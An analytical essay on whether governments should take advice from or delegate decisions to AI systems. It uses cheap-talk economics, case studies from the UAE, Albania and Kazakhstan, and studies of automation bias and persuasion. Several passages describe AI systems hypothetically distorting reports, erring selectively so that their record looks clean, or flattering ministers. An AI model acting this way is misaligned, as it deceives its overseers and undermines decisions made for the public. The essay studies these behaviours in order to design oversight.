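Economists have studied a simple form of the choice between advice and delegation since the 1980s. Suppose that six months after the first vaccine purchase, the health ministry can order more doses. The country needs θ million more, and the minister considers every value of θ from zero to one equally likely. The AI system knows θ but aims for θ + b, where b is its bias. If b is 0.1, it aims for 100,000 more doses than the country needs, perhaps because its training rewarded it for preventing deaths regardless of cost. The loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 and an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04.

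A minister who decides alone should order half a million doses. Her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. If she gives the system full control, it always orders b too many, and the loss is b². At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.010, so she does much better by delegating.

If the minister instead took the system's advice and made the decision herself, she could not correct for its bias by subtracting it. A system that expected her to subtract 100,000 would add another 100,000 to its report, and she would then have to subtract more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an adviser in this position reveals only a range in which the true figure lies. At b = 0.1 the system can credibly send just two reports, "below 300,000" and "above 300,000". The minister responds by ordering the middle of the range, 150,000 or 650,000. The dividing line falls at 300,000 because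 a system that knows the need is exactly 300,000 would prefer an order of 400,000, which is equally far from 150,000 and 650,000.

Koessler (2008), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a set of lecture slides named after the original paper, derives the minister's average loss when she relies on such advice:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

N is the number of different reports the system can credibly send, which is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The first term is the loss from learning only a range if all the ranges were equally wide. The second is the extra loss that arises because each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. At b = 0.1, N is 2 and the loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from delegation.

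The table compares the options at several levels of bias. In the last column, the law also forbids the system from ordering more than 1 − b million doses, which is the best cap in this model.

| Bias b | Minister alone | Strategic advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
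| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When the system's bias b is 0.3, its advice is worthless because it can send only one credible report. Full delegation is worse than letting the minister decide alone, since it helps only when the bias is below about 0.289. A capped mandate still helps, because it lets the system use its knowledge when the need is low and blocks the largest orders.

The figures for advice are also a best case. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course that there is always another outcome in which the adviser's reports carry no information and the minister ignores them. Economists usually assume that both sides reach the most informative outcome available.

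*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that, in general, delegation beats communication when the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. If the minister's own staff had narrowed the need to a range of 200,000 doses, she would lose only about 0.003 by deciding alone, which is less than she would lose by delegating to someone with a bias of 0.1. A ministry that keeps its own experts therefore has less reason to delegate.

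### Vetoes and partial control

Dessein also found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This seems to count against Caputo's accountable person, who accepts or rejects a proposed threshold, but the exception may matter more here because people want a veto over an AI system mainly because they fear an extreme conflict. A government could accept slightly worse decisions in ordinary months to protect against disaster.

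For some decisions, it makes no difference whether an expert advises or decides. *Accept or Reject* examines choices with only two options, such as approving or rejecting a project, where the decision-maker has no information of her own. When advice is informative in that model, it leads to the same outcome as delegation. The adviser recommends some weak projects, but also enough good ones that the decision-maker does best to follow every recommendation. A minister who approves or rejects drugs on an AI system's advice might therefore keep formal authority but never overrule the system, even without automation bias.

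A government could also delegate one task to an AI system and take its advice on a related one. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that giving an agent control over part of the work improves its advice about the rest if the two parts are complements, and worsens it if they are substitutes. Buying vaccine and running the refrigerated lorries that deliver it are complements, because each is worth more when the other goes well. Vaccine and a drug that treats the same disease are closer to substitutes. The ministry might therefore let the AI system run the lorries while it advises on vaccine purchases, but should be warier of letting it control the drug budget while it gives that advice.

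### When nobody knows the bias

All these comparisons assume that the minister knows b. Suppose instead that the AI system has no bias with probability 0.9 and a bias of 1 with probability 0.1. In the bad case it orders a million doses too many and the loss is 1, so the expected loss from full delegation is 0.1. This is more than the 0.083 she expects to lose by deciding alone, so she should keep the decision even though the system is probably unbiased.

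Because the loss grows with the square of the error, large biases can account for most of the expected loss even when they are unlikely. With a possible bias of 1, full delegation is better than deciding alone only if the chance of misalignment is below about 8%. With a possible bias of 10, the chance has to be below one in 1,200.

Limits on the mandate reduce this danger. If the law forbids any order above one million doses, a system with a bias of 1 always orders exactly one million. The loss in that case falls from 1 to one third, and the expected loss falls to 0.033. A cap of 760,000 reduces the expected loss to 0.019, although it sometimes prevents an aligned system from ordering enough. A cap does not help when a system orders too little, so whoever writes the limits needs some idea of which way the system might err.

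Advice also looks better when the bias is uncertain. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that Dessein's main result assumes a commonly known bias, and without this assumption communication can beat full delegation. In the vaccine example, an aligned system reports the true need, while a misaligned one always asks for as much as the minister will believe. Her best response is to accept any figure below 760,000 and order 760,000 if the report is higher. Her expected loss is then 0.019, the same as with the best cap. If she took every report up to one million at face value, her expected loss would rise to 0.033.

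A system that always reported θ truthfully would be better still, because the minister could order exactly the right number of doses even if the system would have preferred a different order. For a task like this, a government should therefore care more about whether an AI system tells the truth than about whether it would make the same choice as the minister. Honesty is also easier to check than goals when the facts later become known, as the number of doses needed would.

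A record of past decisions can reveal a constant bias. If the system ordered about 100,000 too many doses in each of 20 rounds, the ministry would notice and could correct for it. An occasional bias is much harder to detect. A system that makes a serious error in one decision in a hundred, at random, has a 37% chance of making none in its first hundred decisions. A clean record would be even weaker evidence of reliability if the system could choose when to go wrong.

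Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof observed this kind of selective behaviour in people. In their laboratory experiment, a manager had to choose one of three projects, but only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations both preferred the same project, while in the fourth their interests were opposed. The manager could take the worker's advice or delegate the choice, and could forbid particular projects. In theory, a manager who delegates should leave the worker free to choose if the chance of agreement is above 70%, forbid the project that hurts her most in a conflict if it is between about 52% and 70%, and allow no choice below that.

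Managers imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, but they often kept the decision themselves and relied on the workers' advice. Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's and distorted it when they conflicted. As a result, advice was more informative than the standard predictions implied. The workers were human, so the findings may not carry over to AI. But if an AI adviser behaved the same way, its record of honest reports would come from situations where it had no reason to lie. A ministry would have to test the AI on cases where its aims might differ from the public's before extending the AI's mandate.

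The model also assumes that a right answer exists. This simplification is reasonable for deciding how many doses to order, but less so for deciding whether nurses or older people should get them first, because two citizens with the same information might disagree about θ itself.

### Why an AI system is not an agency

Administrative law developed to control organisations made up of people. Legislators can summon and question the head of an agency, then compare her answers with the accounts of junior staff. A serious abuse usually needs the cooperation of many officials, any of whom might object, resign or talk to a journalist. A government that runs a thousand copies of one AI model may have no such internal opposition, because all the copies share the same flaws. Using models from several developers to check one another would restore some variety.

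In other respects an AI system is easier to examine than an official. It can keep a complete record of its inputs and outputs, and auditors can rerun a decision as often as they like. Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier than people to explain and correct once someone finds a problem. But the work he cites concerns criminal risk scores, which are far simpler than frontier AI models.

Engineers could in principle replace an AI delegate overnight, but the new model might come from the same company and have the same bias. Parliament could require the ministry to run the allocation by hand for one week each year, which would preserve its staff's skills and show whether the system still did better than people.

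The comparison is weakest on punishment. An official who lies to a court may lose her career or go to prison, and that prospect influences her before she acts. Retraining corrects a model afterwards, but there is no good reason to expect the prospect of retraining to make the model more careful. Penalties therefore have to fall on people and companies. A contract could make the developer pay for each unnecessary dose the system orders, giving the company a reason to find and reduce the bias. This works for measurable errors, but much less well for a poor choice of priorities.

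Agencies also work slowly enough that a court can often block a new rule before it takes effect, but no judge could examine every decision of a system that redirects vaccine shipments each hour. A government could reserve full review for the allocation formula, require a public comment period before anyone changed it, and check a random sample of individual shipments.

Even this depends on judges and auditors who can follow the reasons they receive. Procedure partly makes up for a reviewer's lack of expertise, as when a court reviews an agency's engineering, but other trained people can understand the reasoning of a human agency's staff. A far more capable system, such as the superintelligent authority that Rost analyses, could follow every procedural rule and still give reasons that no reviewer could assess.

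## Governments that have given AI an official role

Several governments have announced official roles for AI, but none of the best-known cases is a clear example of delegation under a written mandate. Announcements can exaggerate an AI system's role, and its title may reveal little about what it does or who is legally responsible for its work.

### The cabinet adviser in the United Arab Emirates

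In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and ruler of Dubai, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. In September 2026 the cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, which may or may not be the same system. *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes 32 specialised AI advisers that work with ministers around the clock, but does not describe a system that is a member of the cabinet.

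For each subject before the cabinet, the advisers estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects and compare the proposal with national priorities and other countries' practice. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), the system links new subjects to relevant past decisions and makes a final recommendation on each. It also monitors how officials carry out the cabinet's decisions. If it works as described, it is an adviser and not just a tool, because its recommendations are a regular part of cabinet business.

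The recommendations draw on an approved list of inputs and sources. This helps keep false information out of cabinet papers, but it also gives influence to whoever approves the list. If the list left out independent research, for instance, the system might repeat a ministry's own account of how well its programme was working.

The system also keeps cabinet business confidential, as cabinets normally do, so the public cannot tell when ministers have overruled it. Confidential advice puts less pressure on ministers than the published recommendations in the vaccine example.

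People still formally make the decisions. WAM (2026) quoted Mohammed Alketbi, an expert in a government programme, who said that AI would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. Another expert, Sultan AlRaeesi, called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. In its account of the launch, WAM mentions standards for confidentiality and cybersecurity but no procedure for checking whether the AI's advice is right. UAE ministers answer to the president and the rulers of the seven emirates, and no elected parliament can dismiss them, so citizens would have little power to punish a minister who followed bad advice.

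At the September meeting the cabinet also approved a system "to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework", with support from AI agents and the Cabinet AI Advisor. The stated aims are continuity and speed, but the wording could cover very different arrangements. AI might be a tool that only writes up what ministers have agreed. It might send ministers recommendations that take effect unless someone objects within, say, two days. People would then formally decide, but a busy cabinet could approve a policy that nobody had read. Or the government might delegate routine decisions to AI. The word "support" suggests that people still make the decisions, but the government would have to publish the framework to make this clear.

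### Moving half of government to AI agents

The cabinet adviser is part of a larger plan. In April 2026, WAM (2026) reported that the government aimed to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "more autonomous execution and decision-making". It also reported that a ministerial council had been renamed the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council reviews policies before they reach the cabinet and supervises the spread of AI through the federal government. Since September it has also had the Cabinet AI Advisor for its own work. A council that promotes and uses a technology has reason to judge it favorably, so a separate body should evaluate the results.

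The first four agents, which the government launched in May, assist employees, so they are closer to tools than to delegates. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) reports that one helps to verify data in tax audits, another supports purchasing teams, a third finds information for customer service staff, and the fourth helps technical teams fix computer problems. The tax agent could still affect people's lives if auditors rarely questioned its findings.

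Officials have described the plan in different ways. Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* reports that in April Sheikh Mohammed called AI an executive partner in government operations. In Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*, the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, said agentic AI "does not replace people". Neither statement makes clear who would be responsible for an agent's mistake.

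In November the UAE cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that a single gateway will control access. At least 90% of the AI agents and models are to run inside secure government infrastructure. A shared platform could make oversight easier, because an auditor could inspect many agents in one place. But a fault or break-in could affect many ministries at once.

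The strategy also aims to halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. The second target is unclear. It may mean 90% fewer errors, which would raise the accuracy of a ministry's outputs from, for example, 80% to 98%. A 90% rise in accuracy itself would be impossible from that starting point, because it would take the figure to 152%. Nobody can check the improvement without knowing the starting figure and how officials define an error.

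The target of moving half of operations to AI is also a poor measure of how much authority people will give up. A health ministry with ten procedures could meet it by giving agents five clerical ones, such as booking appointments and printing certificates, or five that include allocating scarce vaccine. Zawya reports higher targets, of 75%, for the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and for the services of the Presidential Court. These bodies work close to the country's leaders, so it matters more there which tasks the agents take over.

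The claims in these announcements about the systems' abilities come from the government. At the September meeting, the cabinet also approved an AI curriculum for schools, and WAM reported that a pilot and an evaluation had shown positive results. It reported no pilot or evaluation for the Cabinet AI Advisor, and the November figures are targets rather than results.

The government could evaluate the adviser by withholding its recommendations on a randomly chosen half of routine proposals. A year later, officials who did not know which proposals had received AI advice could count how many in each group had needed correction. Without a comparison like this, faster decisions might reflect either better analysis or less scrutiny by ministers.

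### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has given its AI system, Diella, a higher title but fewer duties so far. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet member who "is not present physically but has been created virtually", as quoted in CP24's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). It was supposed to curb corruption in public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. Vox News' *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?* (2025) quotes Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

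Diella's ministerial title had little legal substance from the start. Actualno's *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър* reports that President Bajram Begaj signed individual decrees for 16 ministers but none for Diella. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet mentions Diella only in Rama's entry, as a virtual ministry he is responsible for setting up and running. When the avatar addressed parliament in a recorded video, Rama introduced it as part of his own responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own.

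Diella's practical work has been on the portal. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reports government figures of 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which summarises a *New York Times* article, credits Diella with helping to end a system in which people bribed officials for faster documents and appointments. That would be a real gain, but an ordinary online form could achieve much of it, because applicants would no longer meet officials who could ask for bribes.

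El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear a year later, in September 2026. Reida Kashta, the head of the public procurement agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development. Officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Diella was therefore still a tool, and there was no evidence on whether it could reduce corruption in tenders.

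### What the Constitutional Court decided

The opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that mentioned Diella. The party's 39 deputies argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. However, the court did not decide whether Diella's appointment was constitutional, according to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*.

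The obstacles were procedural. The deputies had asked for a type of review that applies only to general rules, but the decrees concerned one person, Rama. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), a report on the published ruling, adds that the deputies also could not bring a dispute over the division of powers between institutions, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

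The court nevertheless found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet, and that Diella was an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. According to a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the rules on who may hold office therefore do not apply to Diella. This reasoning makes the title difficult to challenge, because it would allow a government to call any software a minister without breaking those rules, as long as the title had no legal effect.

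Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the substance, because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image and conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised. A third judge agreed with the result but objected that the majority had examined questions the deputies never raised, which he argued could make it harder for anyone to bring those questions to court later (Radio Nacional, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, 2026).

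The ruling may matter more for future systems than for Diella. The court held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, so a ministry cannot hand its authority to an AI system merely by relying on it. The court also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data. It is less clear whether parliament could delegate a narrow decision to an AI system by law. If it could, a public body or official would still have to answer for the result.

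Rama is therefore responsible for setting up and running Diella, while the official with legal power over a decision remains responsible for that decision. El País reports that the government never named anyone as legally responsible for what Diella decides. If Diella eventually ranked the bids for a hospital contract, for example, the hospital's purchasing manager would have to answer for the award, even if AI specialists in another agency had designed the ranking and she had no way to check it.

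### The agency that built Diella

AKSHI, Albania's National Agency for Information Society, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still operates it. Anti-corruption prosecutors suspect the agency's leaders of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. According to the prosecutors, some of the bribes were cash delivered in wine boxes. *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists.

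In December 2025 prosecutors announced that the agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest. Antena 3 reported in January that neither woman faced formal charges. By September, according to El País, prosecutors had charged the director and two technology businessmen, and the authorities had frozen more than €40 million in assets. The OCCRP noted that no court had convicted any of the suspects.

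Some accounts turned this into a story about a corrupt AI. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) reports that Vyacheslav Volodin, chairman of Russia's lower house of parliament, told a meeting attended by Vladimir Putin that an AI minister had been caught stealing. The story came from Newsbar, a Croatian satirical website. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) instead accuses people, calling Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. But El País reports no sign that anyone used the platform to commit crimes, and the OCCRP found that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The allegations concern the people who ran the agency and do not show that the government created Diella to hide a crime.

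They still matter for its planned role. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, asked in the *New York Times* whether Diella's creators could have set it up to approve dubious contracts. This would not require secret code. Suppose that two companies bid to supply refrigerated lorries. Company A asks for €8 million and has 10 years' experience, while company B asks for €10 million and has 20 years' experience. The AI system gives the lowest price and the longest experience full marks, and scores the other company in proportion:

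| Weight on price and experience | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 64 + 20 = 84 | A |
| 60 and 40 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 48 + 40 = 88 | B |

The system calculates the scores correctly each time, but changing the weights gives the contract to company B and costs taxpayers another €2 million. A corrupt official could choose the weights after learning who planned to bid. That would be a form of capture, but the result would look impartial because an AI minister has no personal interests.

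Other kinds of corruption happen outside the software. If a company is threatened into withdrawing a complaint, an AI system that scores bids would record only the withdrawal. The OCCRP reports that men abducted the technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe in August 2025, one of them posing as an officer of the anti-corruption prosecutors. Meçe said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

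AI could still make some fraud harder. A system can apply the same weights to every bid and record who changed them and when. The law could require officials to publish the weights before inviting bids and to store the records outside AKSHI, where an independent auditor could read them. Bojan Perkov of the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group, told the OCCRP that no "magic technology" could eliminate corruption, and that spectacular announcements often serve as propaganda. A smaller promise, such as publishing every change to the scoring rules, would be easier to check.

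### A board vote in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, reportedly went further in October 2025 by giving an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board of directors. The fund owns large stakes in the country's oil, uranium and railway companies, so its board makes important economic decisions. If SKAI has an ordinary vote, it helps make those decisions rather than only advising on them.

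However, it is unclear whether SKAI's vote has legal force. The clearest test would be if the human directors tied on a decision, such as whether to sell a railway company, and SKAI's vote broke the tie. If the sale went ahead and would survive a court challenge, SKAI would have real power. If the directors had to vote again without SKAI, or if the human chair had the casting vote, SKAI would in effect be an adviser. As with the vaccine board, someone else would be accountable for the AI system's vote.

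### Ministers who consult chatbots

Ministers also consult AI systems that have no official role. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used chatbots, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion. He remained fully accountable, because the Swedish parliament can remove a prime minister by a vote of no confidence. But parliament can question him about a chatbot's influence only if it knows he consulted one.

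Such use is a much smaller step than appointing an AI minister, but it could affect policy more than Diella has. Diella mostly helps people with paperwork, whereas a prime minister might ask a chatbot whether a reform is a good idea. A government could easily monitor this by requiring ministers to use an approved service for official business and keep records of the exchanges, as many governments already do with ministers' emails.

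### Removing an AI system from its role

The cases differ in who answers for the AI system and how people could remove it:

| Case | Role claimed | Role exercised | Who answers | How it can be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Adviser on every subject before the cabinet | Adviser, by the government's own account | Ministers, to the country's rulers | The cabinet withdraws it |
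| UAE government agents | "Executive partner" | The first four assist staff | The government bodies that use them | The cabinet or the body concerned switches them off |
| Diella in Albania | Minister who will end corruption in tenders | Assistant on an online portal; role in tenders still in development in September 2026 | The prime minister for running it; the competent official for each decision | The prime minister ends the project |
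| SKAI in Kazakhstan | Board member with a vote | Unconfirmed | Unclear for its own vote | The state, as the fund's owner, removes it from the board |
| Chatbots used by Sweden's prime minister | None | Informal second opinions | The prime minister, to parliament | He stops using them |

Rama could drop Diella without disrupting tenders, because Diella does not yet handle them. The UAE cabinet could also stop using its AI adviser and return to papers written by officials. But if AI agents run half of the UAE's government operations by 2028, removing them will be much harder unless staff can still do the work themselves. The government plans to train 80,000 employees to use AI agents, and it could reserve part of that training for doing the work without them.

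## How AI advice affects the people who decide

In most of these cases ministers keep the final decision, and governments offer this as their main assurance that people remain in charge. But a legal right to decide is not enough. Ministers must also be able to assess the advice, be free in practice to reject it, and see options that the AI system did not choose for them. Otherwise, a health minister would still sign every vaccine order, but the AI system would in effect have made the choice.

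### Laws that rely on a human check

Many governments already assume that a person can catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them.

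Green found that policies requiring people to oversee algorithms rarely cite evidence that people can do this, and that most research suggests they cannot do it reliably. He also argues that weak oversight can do harm by making it easier for an agency to adopt a system it should have rejected. The agency can answer critics of a faulty risk score by pointing to the caseworker who reviews it, and then blame the caseworker when the score is wrong.

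A reviewer who catches only one error in five is better than no reviewer if the government would have used the algorithm anyway, but not if it adopted the algorithm because a reviewer was there. Green therefore wants agencies to justify each system in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. An agency without such evidence could not use the algorithm.

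His main examples are judges, police officers and welfare staff who handle many individual cases. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his remark, from a discussion of online platforms, that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule". A minister makes fewer decisions and has staff to help her, but she has to judge advice on subjects from vaccines to railways.

### How well people assess advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People may follow bad advice, or they may miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a minister might order too many vaccine doses because the system recommended that number, or overlook an outbreak because the system raised no alarm.

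Experts sometimes follow wrong AI advice even in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI across a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. The experts must have accepted more than 7% of the bad advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

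Training may help people weigh AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public did. They were also nearly twice as likely to change them when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time.

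Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education gave the cadets better-calibrated trust, but skill at the task may explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject any advice. If skill explains the difference, a minister could be careful with advice about her old profession but too trusting of advice on other subjects.

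Studies in which participants have little at stake may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no evidence all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Where experts did show bias on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

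Advice from language models may be harder to assess than a risk score, because it comes with an explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that people under mental strain are especially likely to skip independent checks. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a minister can easily check a claim that the remote province has no intensive care beds, but not a forecast that vaccinating nurses first will prevent 2,000 infections, however clear the explanation.

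Better advice can also make people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose one AI adviser is wrong in 20 of every 100 recommendations and a minister's staff catch half of its mistakes, so ten get through. A better adviser is wrong in only two, but the staff trust it more and catch only one mistake in ten, so on average 1.8 get through. The minister should still prefer the better adviser, although her staff now add almost nothing to its reliability. But if an update made it as inaccurate as the first, 18 mistakes in every 100 recommendations would get through until the staff noticed.

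### Accepting the advice one already agrees with

People defer to machines selectively. *'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. The officers could therefore resist a faulty recommendation that seemed wrong to them, but a fair system would have trouble correcting their prejudices.

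People sometimes follow advice selectively, when it matches stereotypes about a group. Researchers call this selective adherence, and it can make discrimination worse. In experiments on public decision-making, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They showed no general automation bias, but they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

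Automation bias and selective adherence call for different remedies. A more accurate adviser would improve the health minister's decisions if she deferred to every recommendation, but it might change little except how confident she sounds if she accepts only the recommendations she likes. She could favour older people for electoral reasons and cite the system's recommendations whenever they matched her choice.

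### Agreeable advisers

An adviser that flatters her would make this worse. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, and said the company had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

Flattery makes an adviser's agreement less informative. Suppose a minister is choosing between two plans, her first opinion is right 60% of the time, and an honest adviser is right 80% of the time whether or not she is. When the honest adviser agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises to about 86%. If the adviser instead agrees automatically in half of all cases and gives its honest view in the rest, its agreement raises the chance to only about 69%. A minister who mistakes the flatterer for an honest adviser will still believe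 the chance is 86%, and she will have no bad advice to point to afterwards, because the adviser only endorsed her own plan.

Leaders had agreeable advisers long before AI, because officials may depend on those leaders for promotion. An AI system has no career to protect, so it could in principle tell a minister that her plan is failing when no other adviser will. But if training has taught it to please users, it will tell her what she wants to hear too. It could also affect what her other advisers write. If six officials ask the same model for help with their memos and each mentions what the minister wants, she may receive six endorsements shaped by the same tendency to please.

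A ministry can easily test whether an AI system flatters its minister. It could submit the same briefing request twice, saying once that the minister favours older people and once that she favours nurses. If the recommendation changes with her stated preference, the system is flattering her. The ministry could also leave her opinion out of the request, although a system that remembers earlier conversations might still infer it.

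### Slanted advice

An adviser can also draw people away from their own opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a language model and then submitted a final version. The researchers had instructed some of the models to take a liberal or conservative position, without telling the participants.

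Participants moved their budgets towards the model's politics, even when they belonged to the other party:

| Average change in share of budget, in percentage points | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

On average, a conversation with a model biased toward the other side moved about 8% of the budget. The exchanges were short, averaging about five messages from each participant. In a separate task, biased models also shifted opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage.

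Just over half of the participants who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it made them less susceptible. The comparison is weak because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice bias and the groups were small. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed somewhat less affected, but the same caution applies. The experiment used an old model, GPT-3.5, and measured only immediate effects. The participants playing mayors also had no real voters and no staff who might have objected.

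All the models used similar persuasion techniques, whatever their slant, but their responses stressed different considerations. The conservative model's responses focused more on security, for instance, and the liberal model's on equality. A fact-checker might find no errors in either, so checking an AI adviser's accuracy would not be enough to detect this kind of bias.

### Persuasion by volume

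Newer models can be far more persuasive when someone instructs them to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with either an AI system or a person who argued for it. They did not know which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the subjects, had spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

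The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence and an AI system by 21.3 pence.

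The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it changed people's minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

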